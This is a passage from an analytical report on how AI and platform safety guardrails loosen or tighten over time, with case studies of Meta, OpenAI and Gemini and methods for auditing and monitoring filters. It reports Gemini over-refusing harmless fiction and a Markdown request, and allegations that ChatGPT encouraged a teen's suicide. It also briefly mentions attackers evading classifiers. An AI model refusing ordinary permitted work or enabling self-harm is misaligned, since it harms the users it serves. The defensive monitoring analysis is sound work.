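| January 2025 | Meta requires more confidence before removing posts | Too many mistaken removals | Looser | Both kinds, though misses only indirectly |
| February 2025 | OpenAI leaves self-harm off a list of disallowed content | A lawsuit alleges a push for more engagement | Disputed | None specific to the change |
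| August to October 2025 | OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT's handling of users in distress | A teenager's death and his parents' lawsuit | Stricter | Inadequate answers only |
| October 2025 | OpenAI promises to relax restrictions on ChatGPT | The restrictions made it less useful to many people | Looser | None specific to the promise |
| 2026 | OpenAI makes it easier to refer flagged accounts to police | A mass shooting in Canada | Stricter | None specific to the change |
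| August 2026 | The Gemini app blocks more harmless requests, according to users | Unknown | Stricter | None specific to the change |

### Meta's looser content filters

Meta uses classifiers to find posts that break its rules. Although a Facebook post differs from a chatbot request, Meta must also choose a threshold, and it makes the same two kinds of error. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. Meta was removing millions of posts a day, so it probably made hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day.

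In a January 2025 video, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would keep searching automatically for illegal content and severe violations, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript. It would now act on less severe violations only after someone reported them, and it would require much higher confidence before taking anything down.

Zuckerberg acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff." Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*, which quotes him, interprets the announcement as a tacit admission that Meta's AI could not handle nuanced moderation at scale. Users' complaints may not have been the only pressure on Meta. Social Media Today points out that the new approach also matched President Trump's preferences.

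Meta then turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on improving them, which is suppression. At the same time, it gave other classifiers additional signals, which should improve discrimination. It also raised thresholds and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal.

Meta's enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. Appeals and restored posts also declined in the first quarter. By the second quarter, mistakes were down by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

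Social Media Today notes that a company that removes less content will make fewer mistaken removals even if its classifiers are no better. Meta took action on less content in a range of policy areas, which it attributed partly to the changes.

At the midpoint of Meta's estimate, 150 of every 1,000 removals before the change were mistakes. A 75% cut in mistakes would leave about 38. If Meta still made all 850 correct removals, about 96% of its removals would now be correct. If only 90% of removals were now correct, Meta would be making about 340 correct removals, 60% fewer than before.

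Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision, the share of removals that are correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Those figures are worldwide, while the 75% cut is for the United States, so they cannot show which of the two cases is closer to the truth. They are also not clearly better than the 80% to 90% that the December 2024 estimate implies. Precision also tends to rise with the threshold, as it did in the worked example, even if the classifier has not improved.

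### Did more harmful posts get through?

Meta has evidence about the violations its filters miss, a kind of evidence most chatbot companies don't publish. It samples content, has it labeled for violations, and estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to content breaking a given rule. A prevalence of 0.07% means that seven in every 10,000 views were of content that broke the rule. This method is close to what the research on one-sided feedback recommends, because the samples include content that Meta's filters allowed.

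Prevalence is still an indirect measure of misses. It counts views, so one missed post with a million views raises it more than a thousand missed posts that nobody saw. It can also rise because people post more violent material, even if the filters catch the same share.

For most kinds of violation, Meta reported little change after January 2025. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception.

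| Quarter | Views of violent and graphic content per 10,000 on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2024 | 6–7 | – |
| First of 2025 | About 9 | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Second of 2025 | Increased, but Meta's summary gives no figure | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third of 2025 | 19–20 | Largely changes in reviewers' training and procedures, which affected how they labeled the samples |
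| Fourth of 2025 | 15–16 | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second of 2026 | 20–21 | Real-world events |

The figure roughly tripled in a year and a half, but the increase should not all be attributed to looser filters, because better training for the people who label samples can raise measured prevalence without any change in what users see. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes an earlier increase in violent content to more accurate labeling. Meta also said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence, so the 2026 figures may not be comparable with the older ones either.

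The increase in 2026 probably had a cause that affected more than Facebook's own filters, because Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows that prevalence also rose by five views per 10,000 on Instagram. The cause could be news events, as Meta says, or a new way of measuring on both platforms.

The best evidence that the looser filters let more through comes from the first half of 2025. Prevalence rose by two or three views per 10,000 in the first quarter, and Meta blamed its own changes for a further rise in the second quarter. It had no obvious reason to invent that explanation, since it was presenting the policy as a success. Meta also tried to reverse the increase, partly by improving its enforcement guidance. It found these misses by looking for them, unlike the provider in the complaint-driven model.

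The evidence on bullying is weaker. The prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 6–7 views per 10,000 to 7–8 in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. It had been higher, at 8–9, in mid-2022, long before the change (Bickert, 2022, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022*). Prevalence rose again in the third quarter of 2025, but the labeling changes affected that figure too.

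Social Media Today uses a different measure, the share of bullying content that Meta found before a user reported it. That share fell by 20% over three quarters, and the outlet concludes that more people were seeing such content. They may have been, but prevalence is a better measure of what people saw. Meta had decided to rely more on user reports, which would have lowered the share even if the company removed the same posts just as quickly.

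One later result looks more like better discrimination. In the first half of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 10–11 views per 10,000 to 7–8, and Meta credits large language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. Overall precision on Facebook stayed around 91%. If both figures are right, Meta caught more of this content without making a larger share of mistakes overall. But precision for this category could have fallen without changing the overall figure much, and the new AI tools for measuring prevalence may have affected the comparison.

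Meta's experience isn't a proper natural experiment because it has no comparison group. The reductions in mistakes were in the United States, so comparing prevalence there with prevalence elsewhere would have been informative, but Meta's summaries don't break prevalence down by country. Filters can also malfunction for reasons unrelated to policy, as in late 2025, when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of mistaken removals.

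The January change was a deliberate loosening, not threshold erosion, because Zuckerberg said beforehand that Meta would miss more violations and accepted this. He did not say how many more. Meta kept stricter treatment for severe violations and for teenagers, so the loosening applied only where it thought a miss would do less damage.

### OpenAI's rules on self-harm and the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. In October they amended the complaint to claim that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its safeguards and that their son died as a result.

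*OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) describes the changes at issue in OpenAI's written rules for its models. In July 2022, the rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that." In May 2024, before the release of GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the rules so that the model "should not change or quit the conversation" but "must not encourage or enable self-harm." In February 2025, OpenAI introduced a list of disallowed content that did not include self-harm, though the ban on encouraging or enabling it remained elsewhere in the rules.

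*News Alert* (2025), a plaintiff-side summary of the amended complaint, says that OpenAI made both changes to increase engagement. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told Ostrovsky that the rules had become contradictory and that OpenAI had cut months of testing to a week to beat Google's Gemini. If he is right, the pressure came more from competition than from complaints about false alarms.

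It is debatable whether the 2024 change made the guardrail looser or just different. A flat refusal may leave someone in distress with nobody to talk to, so keeping the conversation open could be safer. That depends on whether the model can stay in a long conversation about self-harm without making things worse, which a model that refuses at once doesn't need to do.

The allegation about February 2025 depends partly on timing. Ostrovsky reports that Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred in April, and that the share concerning self-harm rose tenfold. One would expect this if the chatbot had become more willing to engage with the subject, but also if his condition was getting worse for other reasons. A change in written rules doesn't by itself show when, or how much, the model's behavior changed. The family's lawyers must also prove that OpenAI knew of the risks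 and disregarded them.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, the company said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context.

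The number of referrals does not show whether the safeguards worked, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still give a harmful answer later in the same conversation. The hospital evidence also suggests that people may respond less to a warning they have seen many times, although a person in crisis is in a very different position from a doctor dismissing an alert.

The allegation remains unproven. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge combined Raine's case with 12 others for shared proceedings, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports. By December 1, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues it is a service, which would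 protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

### Stricter handling of distress, then a promise to relax

OpenAI announced plans for stronger safeguards on the day the Raines sued. It said it wanted to refine how it blocked content and make emergency services easier to reach, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In September 2025, OpenAI began switching some emotionally sensitive conversations to a model that reasons before it answers. Many users protested that they were no longer talking to the model they had chosen.

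OpenAI later said that its work with mental health experts had led to 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards. That figure measures how well ChatGPT responded to people who seemed to be in distress, but it doesn't count the users whom the system mistook for people in distress, who had the most reason to complain.

On October 14, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said the company now had new tools and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. The Raines filed their amended complaint eight days later.

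Altman's reasoning was sound if the new tools could distinguish users in distress from everyone else, but his post gave no error rates to show that they could.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14, exactly a year after Altman's post. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe. They also allege that some guardrails are easy to get around and that OpenAI released models without enough testing.

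One of the private lawsuits filed the same day concerns a death in April 2026, after OpenAI announced its stronger safeguards. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when his son talked about killing himself. If that is true, the stricter system still missed a serious case. One case cannot show whether it misses fewer than before. OpenAI would have to publish comparable figures from before and after the change.

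These states and families want OpenAI to be stricter, while the users who protested in September wanted less interference, so a provider can face strong pressure from both sides at once. The protests reached OpenAI within days, but the states sued more than a year after the events in the Raine case.

### When to tell the police

A company can also respond to a flagged conversation by reporting the user. In February 2026, an attacker carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the year before because of violent content, but had not told the police because it judged that the case did not meet its standard for a referral. After the shooting, it changed that standard so that it could refer more cases.

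OpenAI's system had detected this user, so the failure was in deciding what to do next, as at Target in 2013. A better classifier might not have helped in either case.

With a lower standard for referrals, OpenAI will report more dangerous people but also more harmless ones. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the accounts flagged for violent content belongs to someone who will carry out an attack. The number is invented, but planned attacks are rare compared with violent fiction, dark jokes and anger. If OpenAI referred every flagged account, it would report 9,999 other people for each attacker. A visit from the police is also much worse for an innocent user than a refused request.

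Complaints may do little to correct unnecessary referrals to police, because users know when a chatbot refuses a request but may never learn that the company gave the police their name. A failure to report someone who later carries out an attack, however, can become international news. Because these failures are more visible, the usual pressure to loosen guardrails could turn into pressure to report too many people.

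OpenAI faces a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff says that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Google's filters: off by default, stricter in the app

Google has loosened the default settings of the filters it offers to developers. By default, the filters for early Gemini models blocked content they rated as having a medium or high probability of being unsafe. In September 2024, Google released two updated Gemini 1.5 models and said it would no longer apply the filters by default, so that developers could decide what suited their product. Later models kept the looser default.

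This change comes closest of any in this record to steady loosening. The adjustable filters were on by default for the early models and are now off unless a developer turns them on. But Google still applies some protections that developers can't turn off, such as those against content that endangers children, and the models are also trained to refuse some requests. The default therefore shows that developers decide how strict the adjustable filters are, but it doesn't measure how much harmful content Google's models produce.

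Some developers believe Gemini has become stricter. In *Full responses now get erased instead of stopping generation*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a fiction writer describes switching to Gemini 2.5 after becoming dissatisfied with GPT. The writer saw Gemini 3.0 as a further improvement, but says a later update blocked normal creative work. Other developers complain that responses disappear while the model is writing them, even with the adjustable filters off. Another layer of protection might be responsible, in which case Google could have loosened one guardrail while tightening another.

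The same complaint reached a wider public on August 6, when Israel Hayom (2026) reported that some Gemini users thought Google had tightened its safety systems and usage limits unusually sharply. Developers and other heavy users complained more about the model itself, which they said forgot information from a few prompts earlier and made basic logical errors.

An app update followed around August 26. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), an unsigned post on the blog The AI Downside, collects complaints that the app then refused ordinary fiction and treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. It also cites an app-tracking site's finding that the app's rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed. Israel Hayom's earlier report shows that at least some complaints began before this update.

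The drop in ratings is a sign of real dissatisfaction, but it does not show that stricter filters were the cause. Users angry about a model losing context would also have left bad reviews. Without the earlier conversation, a model may also misclassify harmless requests because it is less able to distinguish them from harmful ones, even if its threshold for refusing has not become stricter.

One user's tests suggest the same. In 26 cases, they found that Gemini blocked harmless character descriptions but let explicit images through. If a single classifier handled both, it either became worse at telling harmless content from explicit content or was never good at it. But text and images may go through different classifiers with different thresholds. The blog reporting these tests also gives two different dates for them, which makes its account somewhat less reliable.

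According to the blog, Google's release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models." The company may have been responding to misuse, a legal risk or a fault in the previous version, or it may not have intended to change the filters at all. Without an explanation or error rates, this episode is evidence of little more than users' ability to notice an apparent tightening almost immediately.

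### Steady loosening, swings or better discrimination?

The record fits swings between loosening and tightening better than steady loosening. Companies have usually loosened their guardrails to reduce false alarms or make a product more useful, and tightened them after a specific event, such as a death or a lawsuit. Anthropic also tightened Fable 5's safeguards after one reported bypass, during a longer period of loosening. OpenAI promised to relax ChatGPT's restrictions less than two months after announcing stronger safeguards. This sequence only partly resembles the yearly scandal cycle in the complaint-driven model, because Altman said new tools had made the relaxation safe.

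False alarms probably also fell partly because models got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Newer models understand context better than Llama 2 did, and they can more easily recognize that killing a computer process is harmless. But companies have seldom shown how much of the improvement came from this. Even Meta, which published evidence on both kinds of error, changed its thresholds and classifiers at the same time and later changed how it measured the results.

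The publicized cases are a biased sample of all changes. Users quickly notice when a guardrail becomes stricter, and they post about it. A company that reduces false alarms has good reason to say so. A small, unannounced loosening is much less likely to become public, unless something goes badly wrong and lawyers search old versions of the rules, as they did in the Raine case. Threshold erosion would consist largely of such small changes, so its near absence from the public record is weak evidence that it is rare.

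Running the same test on successive models avoids much of this problem, because researchers need not wait for a complaint or a scandal. In both pairs of models from *AgentAbstain* described earlier, the newer model had the looser threshold, and OpenAI's newer model missed more of the tasks it should have held back from than its predecessor did, despite better discrimination. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend across the industry, and holding back from an unsuitable task is not the same as refusing a harmful request. Still, a company that measured only how many harmless requests its model refused would overlook a change like OpenAI's.

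## How to detect a guardrail that is weakening

A provider receives complaints without any effort, but it has to look for misses. It can audit the requests its guardrail allowed, plant known threats among them, compare each new version with a fixed baseline, or track how often the guardrail fires.

### Auditing the allowed requests

In an audit, someone reads a sample of allowed requests and judges whether each was harmful. This corrects the one-sided feedback that complaints provide. In the worked example with a threshold of 2, the guardrail allows about 977,000 requests a day, 500 of them harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about five of the harmful ones. At a minute per request, reading that sample would take one person about a month.

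Most misses score just below the threshold, so auditors find more of them by sampling more heavily there. To estimate the total, they must weight each miss by the number of requests it represents. If they read 4,000 of the 136,100 allowed requests that scored between 1 and 2, each miss they find there counts as about 34 misses.

| Score | Allowed requests a day | Misses a day | Random sample: requests read | Misses found | Weighted sample: requests read | Misses found | Each miss stands for |
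|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 136,100 | 341 | 1,390 | 3.5 | 4,000 | 10.0 | 34 |
| 0 to 1 | 341,100 | 136 | 3,490 | 1.4 | 4,000 | 1.6 | 85 |
| Below 0 | 499,500 | 23 | 5,110 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 250 |

The weighted sample finds about 12 misses instead of five for the same effort. It also estimates the daily total more precisely, with a standard error of about 170 misses instead of 220.

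Auditors can sample too heavily near the threshold. If they read 8,000 requests from the top band, 1,500 from the middle and 500 from the bottom, they would find about 21 misses. But their estimate of the total would be slightly worse than the random sample's, because each miss found in the bottom band would add about 1,000 to it. Sampling near the threshold is best for collecting training examples, but a provider that wants to know whether its guardrail is weakening must also keep reading low-scoring requests. A new attack may be among them if attackers have found wording that the classifier scores as innocent.

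Small changes take a long time to detect. Raising the threshold from 2 to 2.5 would increase misses from 500 to 691 a day, but a random sample of 10,000 would contain about seven misses instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling the two settings apart with reasonable confidence would take about a month of daily samples from each.

An AI judge could do the reading, but if it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, it would report ten of them in each random sample, twice the number of real misses. People could easily recheck those 15 reports, but doing so would not reveal the misses that the judge overlooked. A judge trained on data similar to the classifier's may overlook the same harmful requests that the classifier did.

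Audits reveal little about very rare harms. If auditors check 10,000 allowed requests and find none about pathogens, there could still be almost 300 a day, by the rule of thumb from the hospital trials. Auditors also can't see what a user did with an answer, and they may miss a harmful project split into innocent-looking requests.

Meta publishes the results of such audits for Facebook and Instagram as prevalence estimates. Claude's self-assessments of Fable 5 conversations cover far more traffic than a sample would, but Anthropic's published accuracy figure for them does not measure how many cases they miss in total.

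### How rarity distorts people's judgment

People searching for something rare often miss it when it appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to this low-prevalence effect in 2005, and many experiments have since replicated it. In a typical one, people look for a letter T among Ls, and the researchers vary how often a T appears. Miss rates can climb from 10% to 30% or 40% when the T becomes rarer and nothing else changes, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

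A meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications found that people are much less willing to report a target when targets are rare, but not clearly worse at telling targets from other items. In signal detection terms, the criterion (c) rises and sensitivity (d′) stays about the same, as happens when a provider raises a guardrail's threshold. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

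Harmful requests are much rarer in an audit than targets in most of these experiments. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches by people playing a game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the worked example, about 0.05% of allowed requests are harmful. Reading text differs from scanning pictures, but an auditor might well overlook some of the five misses in a random sample.

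*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite effect. Participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from purple to blue, and judged whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called "not blue." In further experiments, people judged neutral faces threatening more often when threatening faces became rare, and rejected ambiguous research proposals more often when unethical ones became rare. Neither warning people that blue dots would become rarer nor paying them to be consistent prevented the shift.

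Feedback explains much of the disagreement. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had the same people judge dots with and without being told after each answer whether they were right. When the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more if they did not. Feedback let them see that a growing share of their mistakes were false alarms. Without it, they may have tried to compensate after noticing only that they kept answering "no."

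Expertise does not remove the effect of feedback. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested medical professionals and novices on images of blood cells, including abnormal cells that can be a sign of leukemia. With feedback, both groups became less willing to call a cell abnormal when abnormal cells were rare, though the shift was smaller among the professionals. Without feedback, neither group changed much. The paper also cites experiments in which telling people that targets were rare was enough to make them more reluctant to report one.

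An auditor of AI conversations could therefore flag too many as harmful or too few. Auditors rarely learn whether they were right, and "harmful", like "blue", has a vague boundary, so their definition of harm is more likely to widen. But they probably know that harm is rare, which makes them more likely to miss it. If their definition does widen as harm becomes rarer, an improving guardrail will seem to have stopped improving.

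The reverse is more dangerous. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots *more* common, people became less likely to call a given dot blue. Auditors may likewise grow more tolerant as a weakening guardrail lets more harmful requests through, which would hide part of the weakening. A provider can check for this by mixing requests it labeled long ago into the auditors' work and comparing the new labels with the old ones.

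### Planting known threats

Airports routinely test baggage screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

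These scores are useful only if the planted threats look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, deliberately including extra images that screeners had missed. After correcting for this, they found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. In some, an object seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and in others a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Such problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of the images of bags. A screener who learns to spot these oddities could score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

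Planted threats can also improve detection by making threats less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a T in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Some also saw 50 extra displays scattered among the rest, each with a T that the software pointed out afterward. This helped them find more of the other Ts without increasing false alarms. But when people had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra displays contained that letter. Planting requests about malware might therefore do little to help auditors notice fraud.

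Earlier attempts to help people notice rare targets had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports a similar test with trained airport screeners. The screeners found more weapons during a burst, and the improvement continued when weapons became rare again.

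An AI provider could plant 100 known harmful requests in its auditors' random sample of 10,000, so that about 1% of what they read is harmful instead of 0.05%. If the auditors catch 80 of the planted requests and four real harmful ones, they have probably overlooked about one more real one. This estimate assumes that the planted requests are as hard to recognize as the real ones.

The provider could also send known harmful requests through ordinary accounts to test the guardrail as users encounter it. This would reveal a forgotten exclusion or a routing mistake that a laboratory test might miss, but not an attack that nobody at the company had thought of.

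Anthropic's tester study of Claude Code also used planted threats, but it was a single experiment, whereas airports test their screeners continually.

### Comparing each version with a fixed baseline

A provider can miss a gradual weakening if it compares each version only with the one before. Suppose a guardrail misses 2% of harmful requests at launch, and each of ten updates raises that rate by 0.3 percentage points. If the provider tests every version on 1,000 fresh harmful prompts, the measured rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so the increase from any single update is hard to distinguish from chance.

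| Version | Miss rate | Rise since the previous version | Rise since launch | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2.0% | – | – | 0 |
| Update 1 | 2.3% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | 0 |
| Update 2 | 2.6% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points | 3 |
| Update 3 | 2.9% | 0.3 points | 0.9 points | 9 |
| Update 4 | 3.2% | 0.3 points | 1.2 points | 18 |
| Update 5 | 3.5% | 0.3 points | 1.5 points | 30 |
| Update 10 | 5.0% | 0.3 points | 3.0 points | 135 |

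A common alarm limit in quality control is three standard deviations, here about 1.3 points. The rise since launch passes this limit at the fifth update, though chance could bring the alarm earlier or later. The limit assumes that the provider knows the launch rate accurately. If the provider also tested the launch version on only 1,000 prompts, the launch rate would be uncertain too. The limit would then grow to about 1.9 points, and the rise would not pass it until the seventh update. It is therefore worth testing the launch version on many more prompts.

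The last column belongs to a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small excesses instead of judging each test separately. After each test,

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + misses − 20 − 3)

Here 20 is the number of misses expected at the launch rate, and 3 is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up. With the alarm set at a sum of 20, the chart also responds at the fifth update, so it is no faster in this case. It is faster when one small loosening persists. If a single update raises misses from 20 to 26 and they stay there, only about one test in 14 will exceed the three-standard-deviation limit. The sum grows by an average of three per test, so it exceeds 20 after about seven tests.

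The provider can detect smaller changes by running the old and new versions on the same prompts. The uncertainty then comes only from prompts on which the versions disagree. If an update adds three misses and removes none, the standard error of the change is about 1.7 misses, compared with about 6.5 if the versions were run on different prompts.

A set of test prompts eventually stops being useful, because developers tune the classifier until it handles them and attackers move on to other methods. The prompts that replace them may be harder, so the provider has to keep a working copy of the launch version and test it on the new set too. Suppose the launch version missed 2% of the old set and the current version misses 5% of the new one. If the launch version misses 4% of the new set, harder prompts account for two of the three extra percentage points and the weaker guardrail accounts for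 one.

A company may also change its policy on what counts as harm, as Anthropic did for searches of source code. Scoring each version of the guardrail under both the old and new rules would show how much of a change in the miss rate came from the policy.

Anthropic used an automated attacker to compare Fable 5.1 with Fable 5, but for the August biology update it published no miss rate that outsiders could use as a baseline. Even a well-kept baseline covers only the kinds of harm included in the test prompts.

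### Watching how often the guardrail fires

Counting flags is the easiest check, because nobody has to judge whether any of them was correct. It can reveal a guardrail that has stopped working, which users may not report. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigates four faulty alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Two had partly or completely stopped firing, and both faults lasted more than two years.

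One of these alerts reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert. It kept working for existing patients, whose records still had the old code, but failed for new ones. The number of alerts therefore fell slowly as new patients replaced existing ones. One of the researchers discovered the fault by accident in February 2013, when the alert failed during a demonstration. By then, about 9,800 of an expected 33,300 alerts had failed to appear.

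The team then graphed the firing rates of all 201 active alerts. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped abruptly in 2009 and returned just as abruptly in 2011. Someone had apparently added conditions about sex and smoking status by mistake and left their values blank, so the rule could never be true. Over 850 days, about 177,000 alerts failed to appear, though many would have been repeats for the same child. The similar reminders for children of other ages kept working, so a count of all alerts combined could easily have hidden the failure. Staff were supposed to log changes but had not logged this one, and the researchers had to restore backup tapes to find out what had happened.

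The other two faults produced too many alerts, and users began reporting them almost immediately. After one software upgrade, the system recommended mammograms and Pap smears for a two-month-old boy. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 hospital information officers, and 27 had experienced malfunctions. Users' reports had revealed faults at 24 of the hospitals, while reviews of alert performance had revealed them at only six. The sample was not representative, but relying on users' reports makes false alarms more likely to be found than misses.

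Such faults often come from changes elsewhere in the system. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organizations, including faults caused by updated codes, software upgrades and problems moving alerts between systems. An AI guardrail could fail in the same way if, for example, an update changed the format of the text its classifier receives.

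A firing rate shows changes in the threshold much more clearly than it shows misses. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 2 to 2.1 cuts flags by 21%, from about 23,200 to 18,300 a day, while misses rise only from 500 to 540. If attackers instead find a wording that lets them evade the classifier with half of the harmful requests it now catches, misses rise from 500 to 750, but flags fall by only 1%, which would be hard to notice among ordinary daily changes in traffic. A better classifier can also reduce flags, so a fall in the rate is a reason to investigate but not proof of weakening.

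A rising approval rate among human reviewers is just as ambiguous. Yu and colleagues suggest showing people who review agents' code how their approval rate has changed, along with any defects later found in that code. They also suggest giving long runs of approvals a second check.

Anthropic's published fallback figures for Fable 5 are related to firing rates. Biology fallbacks dropped 85% after an announced update. If they had dropped without one, the company would have had good reason to suspect a fault like those in Boston.

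## Rules against loosening, and ways to cut complaints without it

A provider that finds its guardrail has weakened still has to tighten it while users complain about false alarms. It can set rules in advance about who may loosen the guardrail and on what evidence. It can also reduce complaints by reducing the number of false alarms.

### Limits that complaints cannot move

A fixed floor is a minimum of protection that no complaint or approval can lower. One example is the set of actions that Claude Code's auto mode never approves, which Anthropic calls hard denies. Organizations can add their own hard denies, which apply even when an employee asks for an exception.

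A tired user can still get around a hard deny by leaving auto mode, and many probably will. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that turns off all permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

In the complaint-driven model, a floor is an upper limit on the threshold. With 1% of false alarms and 5% of misses reported, the threshold settled at 2.67, and 750 harmful requests a day got through. A limit of 2 would hold misses at 500 a day. But the threshold would stay at that limit, and about 230 complaints would still arrive every day. Managers would be under constant pressure to raise the limit, so the floor would last only if they could not change it.

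### Harder to loosen than to tighten

A company can demand more evidence for loosening a guardrail than for tightening it, as Kim and colleagues' system allows. But requiring more complaints does little good. If the provider in the model required twice as many complaints for each increase in the threshold, the threshold would settle at about 2.47, and 680 harmful requests a day would still get through. Complaints contain no information about misses, however many arrive. A better rule would require the company to measure misses, for example through an audit or a comparison with the launch version, before loosening the guardrail. In an emergency, staff could tighten it without that measurement, as long as they reviewed the change soon afterward.

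Exceptions can also be set to expire, but this helps only if someone checks whether each one is still needed. Suppose a security team adds ten exceptions a month. With no expiry dates, 600 would be in force after five years. If each lasts three months and the team renews half of them, the number levels off at about 60. But if tired staff renew 95% with a quick click, it eventually climbs to 600.

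Staff who handle complaints are badly placed to set thresholds, because they hear constantly from annoyed users and almost never from victims. OpenAI released a flawed GPT-4o update because it gave positive signals from users more weight than its expert testers' doubts. A separate team that never hears the complaints may make the guardrail too strict, so it needs figures on both false alarms and missed harms.

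US hospitals already have rules about who may change an alarm. Under the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, an accredited hospital must identify its most important alarms, considering the risk to patients if nobody responds and whether an alarm adds needlessly to alarm fatigue. It must have written policies on when staff may disable these alarms or change their limits, and on who has the authority to set, change or turn off those limits. The new goals replaced an earlier set without adding anything, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025), so the requirement is older than the goals.

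The rule lets each hospital decide its own answers and does not require stricter review for loosening than for tightening. An AI company could still adopt nearly the same list, writing down which flags matter most and who may raise a threshold, add an exclusion or switch off a classifier.

### The FDA's plans for changing medical AI

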